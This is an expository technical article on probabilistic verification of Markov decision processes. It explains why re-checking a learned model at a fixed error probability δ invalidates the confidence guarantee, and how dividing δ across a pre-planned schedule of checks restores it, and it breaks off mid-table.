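# Keeping confidence guarantees valid when a verified model is updated with new data

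## Verifying a model learned from data, and what δ promises

Probabilistic verification uses a mathematical model of a system to work out how likely the system is to meet a stated requirement. For example, it might check that a delivery robot reaches its charging station with probability at least 0.99. Classical methods treat the probabilities in the model as exact, but for many real systems they are unknown, and engineers estimate them from test runs or operating logs. Misleading data can then produce a false result, so the result comes with an error probability δ, the largest allowed chance that it is false. If an engineer repeats the verification whenever new data arrive and quotes the same δ each time, δ is no longer a guaranteed limit on the chance of a false result.

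### The model and its value

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over next states for every state–action pair. P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a. A policy picks an action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, only the next state is left to chance.

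A reachability property concerns the probability of eventually entering some set of goal states. The value of a state is the highest such probability that any policy achieves from there. Reachability is less narrow than it looks, because a standard construction turns richer requirements about the order of events into questions of this kind. The value satisfies an equation named after Richard Bellman:

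V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′), with V = 1 in goal states.

Value iteration solves the equation by starting from 0 everywhere outside the goal and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. The values increase towards the true ones.

Most of the arithmetic that follows uses a small example in which a robot must pick up a part and then place it. Each step either succeeds or ends the task in failure, and the whole task must succeed with probability at least 0.90. Each state has only one action, so the value of the starting state is p₁ · p₂, the product of the two steps' success probabilities. Both true probabilities are 0.96, so the true value is 0.9216 and the robot meets its requirement. The verifier, however, has access only to trial records, not to the true probabilities.

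### From samples to a worst case

Statistical model checking is the name for verification that relies on sampled behaviour. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, describe the prevalent approach for MDPs as a loop of three steps:

1. Sample: run the system and count how often each state–action pair led to each next state.
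2. Infer: turn the counts into an interval for every transition probability.
3. Solve: compute the lowest and highest values that those intervals permit. If the answer is not good enough, go back and sample more.

The inference step produces an interval MDP, in which each transition probability can take any value between a lower and an upper limit, as long as the probabilities leaving each state–action pair add up to one. Robust verification computes the worst value over all the models that satisfy these constraints. The literature describes the worst case as the choice of an opponent called nature. After the policy picks an action, nature picks the least favourable distribution that the intervals allow.

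*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a tutorial by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), describes a quick way to solve the opponent's problem. Every successor first gets its lower limit. The leftover probability then goes to the successors in order of value, worst first, up to each one's upper limit, until none remains. For example, three successors might have values 0, 0.5 and 1 and intervals [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.4, 0.6]. The lower limits add up to 0.7, leaving 0.3. The worst successor gets 0.2 of this, which brings it to its upper limit, and the middle one gets the last 0.1. The resulting distribution (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) has an expected value of 0.55, which replaces the sum in the Bellman equation. Repeating this at every state–action pair gives the robust value of the whole model. In the pick-and-place task, the calculation reduces to multiplying the two lower limits.

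*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gave the first version of this loop that was practical for MDPs with no bound on running time. In one of its examples, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability. After five samples, four of which hit the dead end, the paper's formula gives the dead end a probability of at least 0.32, so the upper bound on the value drops from 1 to 0.68. An earlier method needed more than a billion steps before its first update on the same example.

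All of this assumes that the verifier knows which transitions exist, even if it doesn't know their probabilities. The assumption matters because no finite number of samples can rule out a rare transition that has never occurred. If a coin has landed tails on every toss so far, the probability of eventually seeing heads could still be either 0 or 1. Kueffner and colleagues therefore require either a known list of successors or a known lower limit on every non-zero probability. Intervals that include zero cause a related difficulty, because nature can then remove a transition altogether. Robust value iteration handles this for plain reachability. For more complex temporal requirements, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the problem becomes a game and needs a more demanding kind of automaton.

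### Why containing the true model is enough

Call the true MDP M and the learned set of models C. If M belongs to C, then the lowest value over C cannot exceed the value of M, because M is one of the models over which the solver takes the minimum. So the computed lower bound can be wrong only if C misses M:

Pr(lower bound > true value) ≤ Pr(M is not in C) ≤ δ.

The first inequality follows from logic alone. The second is statistical, and it holds because the verifier builds C so that it excludes M with probability at most δ. All the randomness comes from data collection, and solving the interval MDP adds none.

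When C contains M, the lower bounds for all policies are correct together, including the bound for whichever policy the solver chooses. The solver can therefore choose the policy with the best worst case from the same data that produced the intervals without weakening the guarantee, even though this resembles the double use of data that statisticians warn about. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) states the guarantee in this form for models whose states consist of several variables: with the stated confidence, the learned policy does at least as well as its computed value in every state. An engineer can also check ten different properties on one learned model without lowering the confidence, because all ten results hold whenever C contains M. The same δ does not automatically cover a second set C built later from more data.

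For C to contain M, every one of its intervals must contain its own transition probability. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities of missing, whether or not the misses are independent. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) therefore describes the standard recipe as dividing δ equally among the intervals, one for each possible transition.

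That division is often wasteful. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, point out that a transition with only one possible successor needs no share of δ, and that a pair of successors needs only one share between them, since an interval for p also gives one for 1 − p. The robot's task has four uncertain transitions (success and failure at each step) but only two probabilities to estimate, so each step gets half of δ = 0.05, or 0.025. Multiplying the confidence levels instead of adding the errors, which is valid when the estimates are independent, would raise each share only slightly, to 0.0253.

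### What a fixed-time interval promises

The coverage of an interval is the probability, over repeated data collection, that it contains the true value of p. A fixed-time interval has coverage of at least 1 − δ at a sample size n chosen before anyone sees the data. This guarantee applies to the procedure, since a particular interval computed from the data either contains p or does not.

Verification needs coverage of at least 1 − δ for every possible p, and some familiar intervals don't meet this requirement. Meggendorfer and colleagues reject the textbook normal-approximation interval and others because their coverage can fall below 1 − δ in small samples or reaches it only on average over p. Two intervals that do meet the requirement are common in the field.

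Hoeffding's interval puts the same margin on each side of the observed frequency p̂:

p̂ ± √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The margin depends only on n and δ. Halving it at a fixed δ takes four times the data. The formula has to hold for any p, so it allows for the noisiest case, p = ½, and the margin can be wider than necessary for other values of p.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is computed from exact binomial probabilities. If n trials gave k successes, the lower limit is the p at which k or more successes would have probability δ/2, and the upper limit is the p at which k or fewer would have probability δ/2. With no successes the lower limit is 0, and with no failures the upper limit is 1. The limits have no simple formula, but any statistics library can compute them from the beta distribution. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this interval always lies inside Hoeffding's, so it is the better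 choice whenever the computation is no obstacle. The gain is largest when p is close to 0 or 1, as the success rates of well-built systems tend to be.

### One check of the robot's task

Suppose the engineer decides beforehand to run each step 1,000 times, and can test placing separately from picking up, so that both sample sizes really are fixed. Each step happens to succeed 960 times. With δ = 0.025 per step, Hoeffding's margin is

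√( ln(2/0.025) / 2000 ) ≈ 0.0468.

Each lower limit is then 0.9132, and their product is 0.834. The engineer can therefore report, with confidence 0.95, that the task succeeds with probability at least 0.834.

The requirement was 0.90, so the check has not proved that it is met. The check has not refuted it either, since both upper limits are 1. Clopper–Pearson lower limits on the same counts are about 0.944 each, and their product, about 0.891, is still just short. With 20,000 trials per step and the same success rate, even Hoeffding's margin would shrink to 0.0105, and the product of the lower limits would be 0.9016, enough to pass.

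All these figures use two-sided intervals, but only the lower limits matter for this requirement. One-sided intervals, which replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), would raise the Hoeffding result for 1,000 trials from 0.834 to 0.841. If the engineer knew that both steps shared a single unknown success probability, they could also validly pool the 2,000 trials and use all of δ on one interval, as Schnitzer and colleagues do for transitions with identical expressions.

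An interval misses when it excludes the true success probability, but a miss doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. This robot meets the requirement, so a pass would be correct even after a miss. For a robot whose true value was 0.89, a pass would require a miss, so its probability would be at most 0.05. It would usually be much smaller. At p = 0.96 and n = 1,000, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of about 0.006, and Hoeffding's margin is more than seven times that. δ is an upper bound on the error rate, and the actual rate can be much lower when the interval is cautious.

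### Why anyone repeats the check

An engineer who gets 0.834 when the requirement is 0.90 will probably run more trials and check again. Falling short of the requirement is one of three common reasons for repeating the loop, and they differ in what ends it.

Sometimes the verifier wants the value to within, say, 0.01, and keeps collecting data until the upper and lower bounds are that close. For a single transition and Hoeffding's interval, this is nearly harmless because the margin depends only on n, so the engineer could have calculated the final sample size at the start. Cutting the interval off at 0 and 1 can alter this slightly. For a larger model, the gap between the bounds depends on the estimated probabilities as well as the counts, so the data affect when sampling stops.

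The robot's engineer instead wants to prove a requirement. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe the usual algorithm as stopping when the estimates are "precise enough to prove the property" and otherwise taking more samples. Because sampling stops on a favourable result, a run of lucky trials can cause the engineer to stop and report the requirement as proved.

A deployed system may keep producing new data indefinitely, and someone may act on the result of any check. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) argue that robots on inspection or space missions must continually verify that they can still finish their tasks safely. Their framework learns ranges for event rates from observations of the robot as it works. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), a robot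 that helps a person dress updates its transition probabilities from incoming observations and puts them into precomputed formulas, so each new check takes very little computation.

The moment when such a process ends is called a stopping time if the decision to stop uses only the data seen so far. "After 1,000 trials" and "as soon as the lower bound reaches 0.90" are both stopping times, but the guarantee of a fixed-time interval applies only to the first.

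### Two guarantees

Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, note that the two relevant guarantees look alike on paper but differ markedly for the person analysing the data. A sequence of intervals with the stronger one is a confidence sequence, and *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) calls the property uniform coverage, as opposed to pointwise. With Cₙ for the interval after n samples:

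| | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-time interval | For each n, with probability at least 1 − δ, the interval contains p | for each n: Pr(p ∈ Cₙ) ≥ 1 − δ |
| Confidence sequence | With probability at least 1 − δ, for every n, the interval contains p | Pr(for every n: p ∈ Cₙ) ≥ 1 − δ |

If 10,000 engineers each collect their own data on the same robot and use δ = 0.05, the fixed-time guarantee means that at most about 500 of them have a wrong interval after 1,000 trials, and at most about 500 after 2,000. These may be different engineers, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many are wrong at some point along the way. Under the guarantee in the second row, at most about 500 are ever wrong, so the others have a correct interval whenever they stop.

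## Why repeated verification at a fixed δ breaks the guarantee

A fair coin illustrates the problem. Suppose an experimenter recomputes the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of heads after every toss, using δ = 0.05. The interval cannot exclude ½ in the first five tosses, because even five heads in a row have probability 1/32, which is more than δ/2 = 0.025. Six heads or six tails in a row do exclude ½, which happens with probability 2/64 ≈ 0.031. The next toss at which a new miss can occur is the ninth, if at least eight of the nine land the same way, which has probability 20/512 ≈ 0.039.

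Both probabilities are below 0.05, as the fixed-time guarantee requires. But in 12 of the 512 possible sequences, the interval first misses at the ninth toss, because the one result that differs from the other eight is among the first six. The chance of at least one miss in nine tosses is therefore 0.0313 + 0.0234 = 0.0547, which is more than δ.

### How the errors add up

For any two checks,

Pr(at least one miss) = Pr(first misses) + Pr(second misses) − Pr(both miss).

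If the experimenter used only fresh data for the second check, both checks would miss with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, and at least one would miss with probability 0.0975. In repeated verification, the second check usually adds new data to the old. If the two batches are the same size, a misleading first batch still makes up half of the evidence. About a third of the runs that miss at the first check then miss again at the second, so the probability of at least one miss is about 0.08.

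Statisticians calculated such totals for clinical trials, where doctors wanted to look at the results while patients were still joining. Their figures also apply to confidence intervals, because an interval excludes the true value exactly when the matching significance test rejects it. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how likely a significant result is within the first 50 tests for binomial, normal and exponential data. They also examined whether the increase becomes noticeable only after a very large number of tests. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the totals for normal data, with equally spaced tests at the 5% level. The last column below adds the totals for independent checks.

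| Number of checks | At least one miss, growing data | At least one miss, fresh data each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | almost 1 |
| no limit | 1 | 1 |

So the overall error rises noticeably after a handful of checks. It rises much more slowly than it would if the data sets did not overlap, and a remedy can make use of this overlap. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, report that ten tests at the 1.07% level keep the overall error at 5%. If the ten errors were independent, each test would have to use the 0.51% level.

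The error rate is somewhat lower for coin tosses than for normal data. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives a total binomial error rate of 0.055 after ten checks (the coin calculation above), 0.171 after 50 and 0.227 after 100. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) repeated the binomial calculation by simulation, testing after every toss, and reached about 0.26 by the 150th. The rule in that simulation rejects ½ exactly when the Clopper–Pearson interval excludes it, so these are also the miss rates of a reused Clopper–Pearson interval at p = ½. They start lower than for normal data because the interval cannot exclude ½ at the earliest checks.

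### Why a miss eventually becomes certain

The growth in the table slows down, but the probability of a miss still approaches 1 because old data lose their influence. The correlation between the estimation errors at sample sizes n and m, with n the smaller, is √(n/m). It is 0.71 when the data have doubled and only 0.1 when they have grown a hundredfold. Checks at 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 samples are therefore close to independent, and if checks continue at this spacing indefinitely, a miss is bound to happen.

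Kueffner and colleagues prove this for a broad class of intervals. Their result covers any fixed-time interval that always contains the observed frequency p̂ and whose greatest possible width shrinks in proportion to √(ln(1/δ)/n). Hoeffding's and Clopper–Pearson's intervals both qualify, as does the empirical Bernstein interval, which uses the observed variance. For any such interval and any sufficiently small δ, there is a transition probability p for which

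Pr(for every n: p ∈ Cₙ) = 0.

The proof takes p = ½ and uses the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem. Each sample scores +1 or −1, and Sₙ is the sum of the first n scores. At any particular n, |Sₙ| is typically around √n, but over an endless run its largest excursions grow faster than √n. By the law of the iterated logarithm, with probability 1, the ratio |Sₙ| / √(2n ln ln n) keeps returning to values arbitrarily close to 1 and, for any ε > 0, eventually stays below 1 + ε.

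Suppose now that the interval contains ½ at every n. It also contains p̂, so the distance between the two cannot exceed the interval's width:

|p̂ − ½| ≤ C · √( ln(1/δ) / n ) for some constant C.

The observed frequency p̂ differs from ½ by |Sₙ|/(2n), which by the law of the iterated logarithm comes close to √(ln ln n / (2n)) infinitely often. At a fixed δ, the interval's half-width is a constant times √(1/n). Since ln ln n eventually exceeds any constant, although extremely slowly, p̂ must fall outside the allowed distance from ½ infinitely often, and each time the interval fails to contain the true value. The same argument works for every p strictly between 0 and 1, though the deviations are smaller by a constant factor when p is not ½.

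Making δ smaller doesn't prevent a miss if δ stays the same from check to check. With δ = 0.000001, the constant is larger and the first miss usually comes much later, but it still happens with probability 1. This is consistent with the fixed-time guarantee. At most about 500 of the 10,000 engineers in the earlier example are wrong at any one sample size, but each of them is wrong at some point if the testing never ends.

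Even if repeated checking is certain to produce an interval that misses the true value, it is not certain to produce a wrong verdict. Suppose a single step must succeed with probability 0.90 but actually succeeds with probability 0.89. A false pass requires the lower confidence limit to exceed the true value by at least 0.01, and once there is enough data the estimates no longer stray that far. The chance of a false pass therefore stays below 1 however often the engineer checks. It approaches 1 only as the true value approaches the requirement from below, so repeated checking is most likely to pass a failing system when that system falls just short.

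### The objection that only the last check counts

Learning algorithms for MDPs usually discard every interval except the final one, but the earlier checks can still affect the guarantee. The final interval comes from a method that is wrong with probability at most δ, yet this bound can fail for the interval at which the algorithm stops, because Pr(error | the algorithm stopped) does not generally equal Pr(error). Kueffner and colleagues find that several published correctness proofs assume the two are equal.

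Part of the objection is correct. An early miss does no harm if the engineer keeps sampling and nobody acts on the result. The quantity that matters is

Pr(final interval misses) = Σ over n of Pr(the algorithm stops at n, and Cₙ misses).

The fixed-time guarantee limits Pr(Cₙ misses) for each n separately, but not the sum of these probabilities over all n. It also doesn't limit how often Cₙ misses among the runs that stop at n, and these can be exactly the runs where Cₙ misses.

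The coin example shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose the experimenter tries to prove that the fair coin favours heads, and stops as soon as the lower limit exceeds ½. Everyone who stops is wrong, so the error probability given stopping is 1, even though the lower limit exceeds ½ with probability at most 0.025 at each fixed n. The two-sided total after 50 tosses was 0.171, and heads and tails are symmetric, so the probability of having stopped by then is at least 0.085. After 100 tosses it is at least 0.113.

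Deciding from the data when to stop collecting, or when to report, is called optional stopping. It does not require dishonesty, since the experimenter above follows a rule that looks sensible and reports the full data set.

The guarantee can still hold under some stopping rules, but to hold under every rule it must cover all sample sizes at once. Kueffner and colleagues prove that these two requirements are equivalent. One direction is immediate, because an interval that is correct at every n is correct at the n where someone stops. The other direction uses the rule "stop at the first miss". Nobody could follow this rule without knowing p, but it counts as a stopping time because it uses only past data and p itself. If the interval is wrong with probability at most δ even under this rule, then the probability of ever seeing a miss is at most δ.

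The objection hardly applies to a system in service. If operators may act on the result of any check, every interval must be correct, not only the last one.

### A model in which every answer is wrong

Kueffner and colleagues also build a small MDP on which a valid fixed-time interval, combined with a standard stopping condition, gives a wrong answer every time. The printed version mixes up the indices of the MDP's two transitions, but the argument works if the verifier samples the uncertain transition indefinitely and the certain one hardly at all.

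In terms of the pick-and-place task, the robot picks up the part with unknown probability p, and placing never fails. The true value is p · 1 = p. The verifier doesn't know that placing is certain, gives each step half of δ = 0.05, and multiplies Hoeffding intervals. It tests placing only once. After one trial the margin is √(ln(80)/2) ≈ 1.48, so the interval for placing is [0, 1]. If U is the upper limit for picking up, the interval for the whole task is

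[0, U],

because the lower limit 0 for placing makes the product 0. The verifier keeps testing the pick-up step until this interval is narrower than the desired precision ε, in other words until U < ε.

Suppose p equals ε, say 0.1 for both. Then the verifier stops exactly when U < p, meaning that the interval excludes the true value. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this eventually happens with probability 1, so the verifier always stops with a wrong result.

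The example depends on several coincidences. If ε were larger than p, U would eventually settle between p and ε, and the answer would usually be right. If ε were smaller than p, every stop would still be an error, but most runs would never stop. A reasonable sampler would also test placing more than once. The model's graph shows that placing has only one outcome, so a verifier that knows the graph would not need to estimate its probability. Kueffner and colleagues note that changing this probability from 1 to a value very slightly below it removes that shortcut. With Hoeffding's interval, the wait for U < p would be far longer than any real experiment.

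None of this makes the proofs correct. They assume only that each interval is valid at a fixed sample size and that the algorithm stops once the bounds are close enough. The example satisfies both assumptions, but the conclusion is false for it, so a correct proof would have to use more than these two.

### Stopping rules that do no harm

Repeated looking is harmless when the outcomes have no influence on when sampling ends. Let N be the final sample size, and suppose it is independent of the outcomes. Then

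Pr(C_N misses) = Σ over n of Pr(N = n) · Pr(Cₙ misses) ≤ δ.

An engineer can therefore look at the interval after every trial, provided they stop after a planned number of trials and report only the final interval. They can also stop when the test bench closes for the night, as long as the results didn't affect how fast the engineer worked.

Stopping once Hoeffding's interval is narrow enough is safe for the same reason when the engineer samples a single transition directly. For δ = 0.05 and a margin of 0.01, sampling ends at trial 18,445 whatever the outcomes. In a larger MDP, the number of visits to one state depends on what happened in other states, so the argument no longer applies without modification.

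The Clopper–Pearson interval is different even for one transition, because its width depends on p̂. It is widest near p̂ = ½ and narrowest near 0 and 1, so a run with an unusually extreme frequency stops sooner, before later trials can correct it. For example, suppose δ = 0.1, so that each limit may be wrong with probability 0.05, and sampling stops once the interval is no wider than 0.1. A run without failures stops at trial 29 with a lower limit of 0.902. A run with one failure among the first 29 trials and none afterwards stops at trial 45 with a lower limit of 0.8989. If the true probability is 0.898, both limits are too high. These two outcomes have probabilities of about 0.044 and 0.026, so the lower limit is wrong with probability at least 0.07 instead of 0.05. Errors at the upper limit add to this.

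Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in a simple way without giving up Clopper–Pearson. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, they compute in advance the smallest n at which the interval is narrow enough even in the worst case, p̂ = ½, and always take that many samples. For δ = 0.05 and a margin of 0.01, this needs 9,701 samples, about half the 18,445 that Hoeffding's inequality requires. However, an engineer using this method cannot stop early if p̂ turns out to be close to 0 or 1.

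Stopping when a bound passes a threshold, as the robot's engineer does, is unsafe for either interval. The width of Hoeffding's interval depends only on n, but its lower limit also depends on p̂, so the data still affect when the engineer stops.

### Measured coverage

For width-based stopping on a single probability, a computer can calculate exactly how far coverage falls. Budde and colleagues list every combination of trials and successes at which a method would stop, calculate the probability of reaching each one, and add up the probabilities of those whose interval contains the true p. They use a required confidence of 0.9 and a half-width of 0.05, as in the calculation above.

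The coverage of sequential Clopper–Pearson, which recomputes the interval after every sample, falls below 0.9 for some values of p. This is the clearest evidence against reusing the same δ, because the interval's coverage never falls below 0.9 when the sample size is fixed. The stopping rule must therefore cause the whole shortfall, which Budde and colleagues attribute to a bias towards early termination.

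Coverage also falls below 0.9 with the Chow–Robbins method. The same happens when the method uses the Wald interval, the textbook normal approximation, but that result is harder to interpret because the Wald interval has poor coverage even when the sample size is fixed in advance. *Tandem-width Sequential Confidence Intervals for a Bernoulli Proportion* (Yaacoub, Goldsman and colleagues) describes an extreme case. After one trial, p̂ is either 0 or 1, so the estimated variance is zero and the rule stops immediately. With a half-width of 0.05, the resulting interval misses every p between 0.05 and 0.95. Practical versions avoid this by requiring a minimum number of trials or adjusting the variance estimate.

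Frey's 2010 paper *Fixed-width sequential confidence intervals for a proportion* measured the shortfall in another way, by finding how strict each check has to be for the coverage at stopping to come out right. Frey's rule recomputes a normal-approximation interval after every trial, but estimates the variance from (successes + a)/(n + 2a) instead of p̂, which prevents the immediate stop. Yaacoub and colleagues reproduce the recommended settings. For a true error of at most 0.05, the error allowed at each check must be:

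| Half-width | Error allowed at each check | Extra samples, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.0356 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 0.0433 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 0.0487 | 1% |

The last column follows from the normal quantiles. These corrections are small compared with those in the table for repeated significance tests, where 100 checks raised the error probability from 0.05 to 0.37. Stopping based on width weakens the guarantee much less than stopping at a threshold, because the width depends only weakly on p̂, and p̂ changes little by the time the interval is nearly narrow enough. Chow and Robbins proved that their method's coverage approaches the required level as the half-width goes to zero, but an engineer always works at a positive half-width, where the coverage can still fall short. Frey's figures correct for the normal approximation as well as the repeated checks, so they don't isolate the effect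 of stopping. According to Budde and colleagues, the calculation becomes very hard somewhere between 100 and 1,000 samples.

Software often stops in this way by default. Budde and colleagues examined statistical model checkers that estimate a single overall probability from simulated runs, and found ten that let the user specify a precision. Only Plasma Lab and SBIP used a provably sound method, the Hoeffding-type calculation of n in advance. COSMOS and MultiVeSta used Chow–Robbins by default. PRISM, FIG and HYPEG recomputed an interval based on Student's t distribution, and UPPAAL SMC recomputed a Clopper–Pearson interval. SMC Storm and an earlier version of MODES used a method by Chen that kept its coverage in every test but has no complete proof.

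### The affected algorithms, and why Hoeffding's interval rarely fails

For algorithms that learn a whole MDP, Kueffner and colleagues name six publications that spend the full δ at every inference step:

- *Guaranteed trade-offs in dynamic information flow tracking games* (Weininger, Grover and colleagues, 2021)
- *PAC statistical model checking of mean payoff in discrete- and continuous-time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022)
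- *Robust anytime learning of Markov decision processes* (Suilen, Simão and colleagues, 2022), whose "anytime" promise is of a different kind
- *Strategy synthesis in Markov decision processes under limited sampling access* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2023)
- *Robust control for dynamical systems with non-Gaussian noise via formal abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023)
- *A PAC learning algorithm for LTL and omega-regular objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2024)

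Among the algorithms of this type that they survey, only the one by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger divides δ over the repetitions.

Kueffner and colleagues point out that Frey's analysis of a single probability already contradicts the proofs, since the same estimation problem can be written as a very simple MDP. When they looked for wrong answers from the implementations, which use Hoeffding's interval, they could not find a case that failed reliably. They attribute this to how conservative the interval is.

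At p = ½, the excursions in the law of the iterated logarithm reach √(ln ln n / (2n)), and Hoeffding's margin is √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)). The two are equal when ln ln n = ln(2/δ), that is, when

n = exp(2/δ).

For δ = 0.05 this is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ samples. The robot's steps succeed with probability p = 0.96, which makes the excursions smaller but leaves Hoeffding's margin unchanged, so the corresponding n has more than ten billion digits. The miss that the theorem guarantees therefore does not matter in practice with this interval.

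But unlucky runs can cross the boundary much earlier. For a fair coin and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is about 2.72 standard deviations, so a single check in a large sample misses with probability of about 0.0066. That is about an eighth of δ and below 0.0107, the error probability per test that keeps the overall error of ten equally spaced tests within 0.05. Ten such checks at the full δ therefore happen to be safe here. With a hundred equally spaced checks, a normal approximation gives a probability of about 0.07 of at least one miss. This is modestly above 0.05, and p = 0.5 is the least favourable case.

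The guarantee has further slack when it covers a whole model. The value of the pick-and-place task is overstated only if the product of the two lower limits exceeds the product of the true probabilities. If one limit is slightly too high and the other is well below the true probability, the product is still too low to overstate the value. The robot's high success rates add even more slack. With δ = 0.025 per step, Hoeffding's lower limit cannot exceed a true success rate of 0.96 in the first 1,369 trials, even with a perfect record. At trial 1,370, it can exceed 0.96 only if every trial has succeeded, which has a probability of less than 10⁻²⁴.

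Hoeffding's interval provides this protection because it is wider than necessary, which is also why it needs more samples. A more efficient interval removes the protection. In large samples, the Clopper–Pearson margin for δ = 0.05 is close to 1.96 standard deviations. The excursions reach that size when √(2 ln ln n) = 1.96, which happens at about 900 samples, compared with 10¹⁷ for Hoeffding's interval. If an engineer switches to Clopper–Pearson to save samples but still uses the full δ at every check, ordinary test runs can expose a fault that rarely showed before.

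## Fixing the schedule of checks and dividing δ among them

The simplest fix is to divide δ among all the planned checks. Before collecting any data, the engineer chooses the sample counts at which checks may happen and assigns each check a share of δ. If the shares add up to no more than δ, the probability that any check is wrong is at most δ, so the engineer can stop after whichever check they like.

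### The procedure and its proof

For a single transition probability p, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose increasing sample counts n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < …, which Kueffner and colleagues call a grid.
2. Choose a spending function h with Σ 1/h(i) ≤ 1. Check i gets the share δ/h(i).
3. At nᵢ samples, compute an ordinary fixed-time interval, such as Clopper–Pearson, with δ/h(i) in place of δ.
4. Report the intersection of all the intervals so far, and keep it until the next check.

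Let Eᵢ be the event that the interval at check i misses p. The proof takes three lines:

- Pr(Eᵢ) ≤ δ/h(i), because the engineer chose nᵢ in advance.
- Pr(at least one Eᵢ) ≤ Σ δ/h(i) ≤ δ, by the union bound.
- If no Eᵢ happens, p lies in every interval and therefore in their intersection.

The argument works even for infinitely many checks. Intersecting the intervals does not lower the confidence level, because the guarantee covers all of them together. If the intersection is empty, either some interval missed p or the samples did not all come from the same p. The engineer may look at the data or stop between checks, as long as they report the intersection from the most recent scheduled check and don't compute a new interval.

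In a model with several state–action pairs, each pair gets part of δ, which is divided among the checks on that pair's own schedule. The schedule must be based on the number of visits to that pair. If it is based on the number of simulated runs of the whole system instead, the number of visits by check i is random and can depend on the outcomes. For example, a sampler that chooses actions with good records more often may stop choosing an action after a streak of failures, and that action's visit count then stays at the point where its record looks worst. The first line of the proof does not cover an interval computed at such a count.

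### How fast to spend δ

With Hoeffding's interval, the margin at check i is

√( ln(2h(i)/δ) / (2nᵢ) ).

A smaller share of δ increases the numerator only logarithmically, so the margin shrinks to zero if ln h(i) grows more slowly than nᵢ.

An obvious way to make infinitely many shares add up to δ is to halve them: δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, so h(i) = 2ⁱ. Suppose the engineer combines this with a check after every b samples, so that nᵢ = b·i. The squared margin is then

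( i · ln 2 + ln(2/δ) ) / (2b·i),

which approaches ln 2 / (2b) instead of zero. Each new batch adds b samples, but each halving adds ln 2 to the numerator, and in the long run the two balance.

For the pick-and-place robot with a check every 1,000 trials, the margin never falls below √(ln 2 / 2000) ≈ 0.0186. At an observed success rate of 0.96 per step, the lower limits stay below 0.9414 and their product below 0.887. The robot meets its requirement of 0.90, but testing on this schedule will practically never prove it, however long it continues. Checking more often widens the margin, which stays above 0.058 with b = 100. The Clopper–Pearson interval's margin also has a floor, but a lower one. With b = 1,000, the interval's lower limit for each step settles near 0.952, so the product gets no higher than about 0.907, while the true value is 0.9216. More generally, Kueffner and colleagues prove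 that with evenly spaced checks and any exponential spending function, the greatest possible width does not converge to zero for any interval in the class described earlier.

Shares proportional to 1/i² avoid this. Their sum is finite, because

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.645,

a result that Leonhard Euler found in the eighteenth century. Shares of c·δ/i² therefore add up to c·δ·π²/6, which equals δ when c = 6/π² ≈ 0.608. So check i gets

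6δ / (π²i²), or equivalently h(i) = π²i²/6.

The general definition in the paper by Kueffner and colleagues inverts this constant. Following it literally for squared spending would allocate (π²/6)² · δ ≈ 2.7δ in total, or 0.135 when δ = 0.05. Their description of the experiments uses the correct 6/(π²i²). The sequence δ/(i(i + 1)) needs no constant, since 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … sums to 1.

| Check | Share of δ, halving | Share of δ, squared spending |
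| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 25% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.61% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.15% |

Halving gives the second through fifth checks a larger share of δ than polynomial spending does, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who expects to stop within that range. After the fifth check, its shares quickly become much smaller than the polynomial ones. Kueffner and colleagues show that on any grid, exponential spending eventually gives intervals at least as wide as those from polynomial spending.

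### How far apart to put the checks

The spacing matters because it determines how many checks the engineer has used by the time there are n samples. Kueffner and colleagues work out the combinations. Ignoring constant factors, the greatest width at a check with n samples is √( (g + ln(1/δ)) / n ), where g is the price of repeated checking:

| Sample count at check i | g when shares fall as 1/iᵃ | g when shares fall as 1/aⁱ |
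| --- | --- | --- |
| b·i (evenly spaced) | a · ln(n/b) | (n/b) · ln a |
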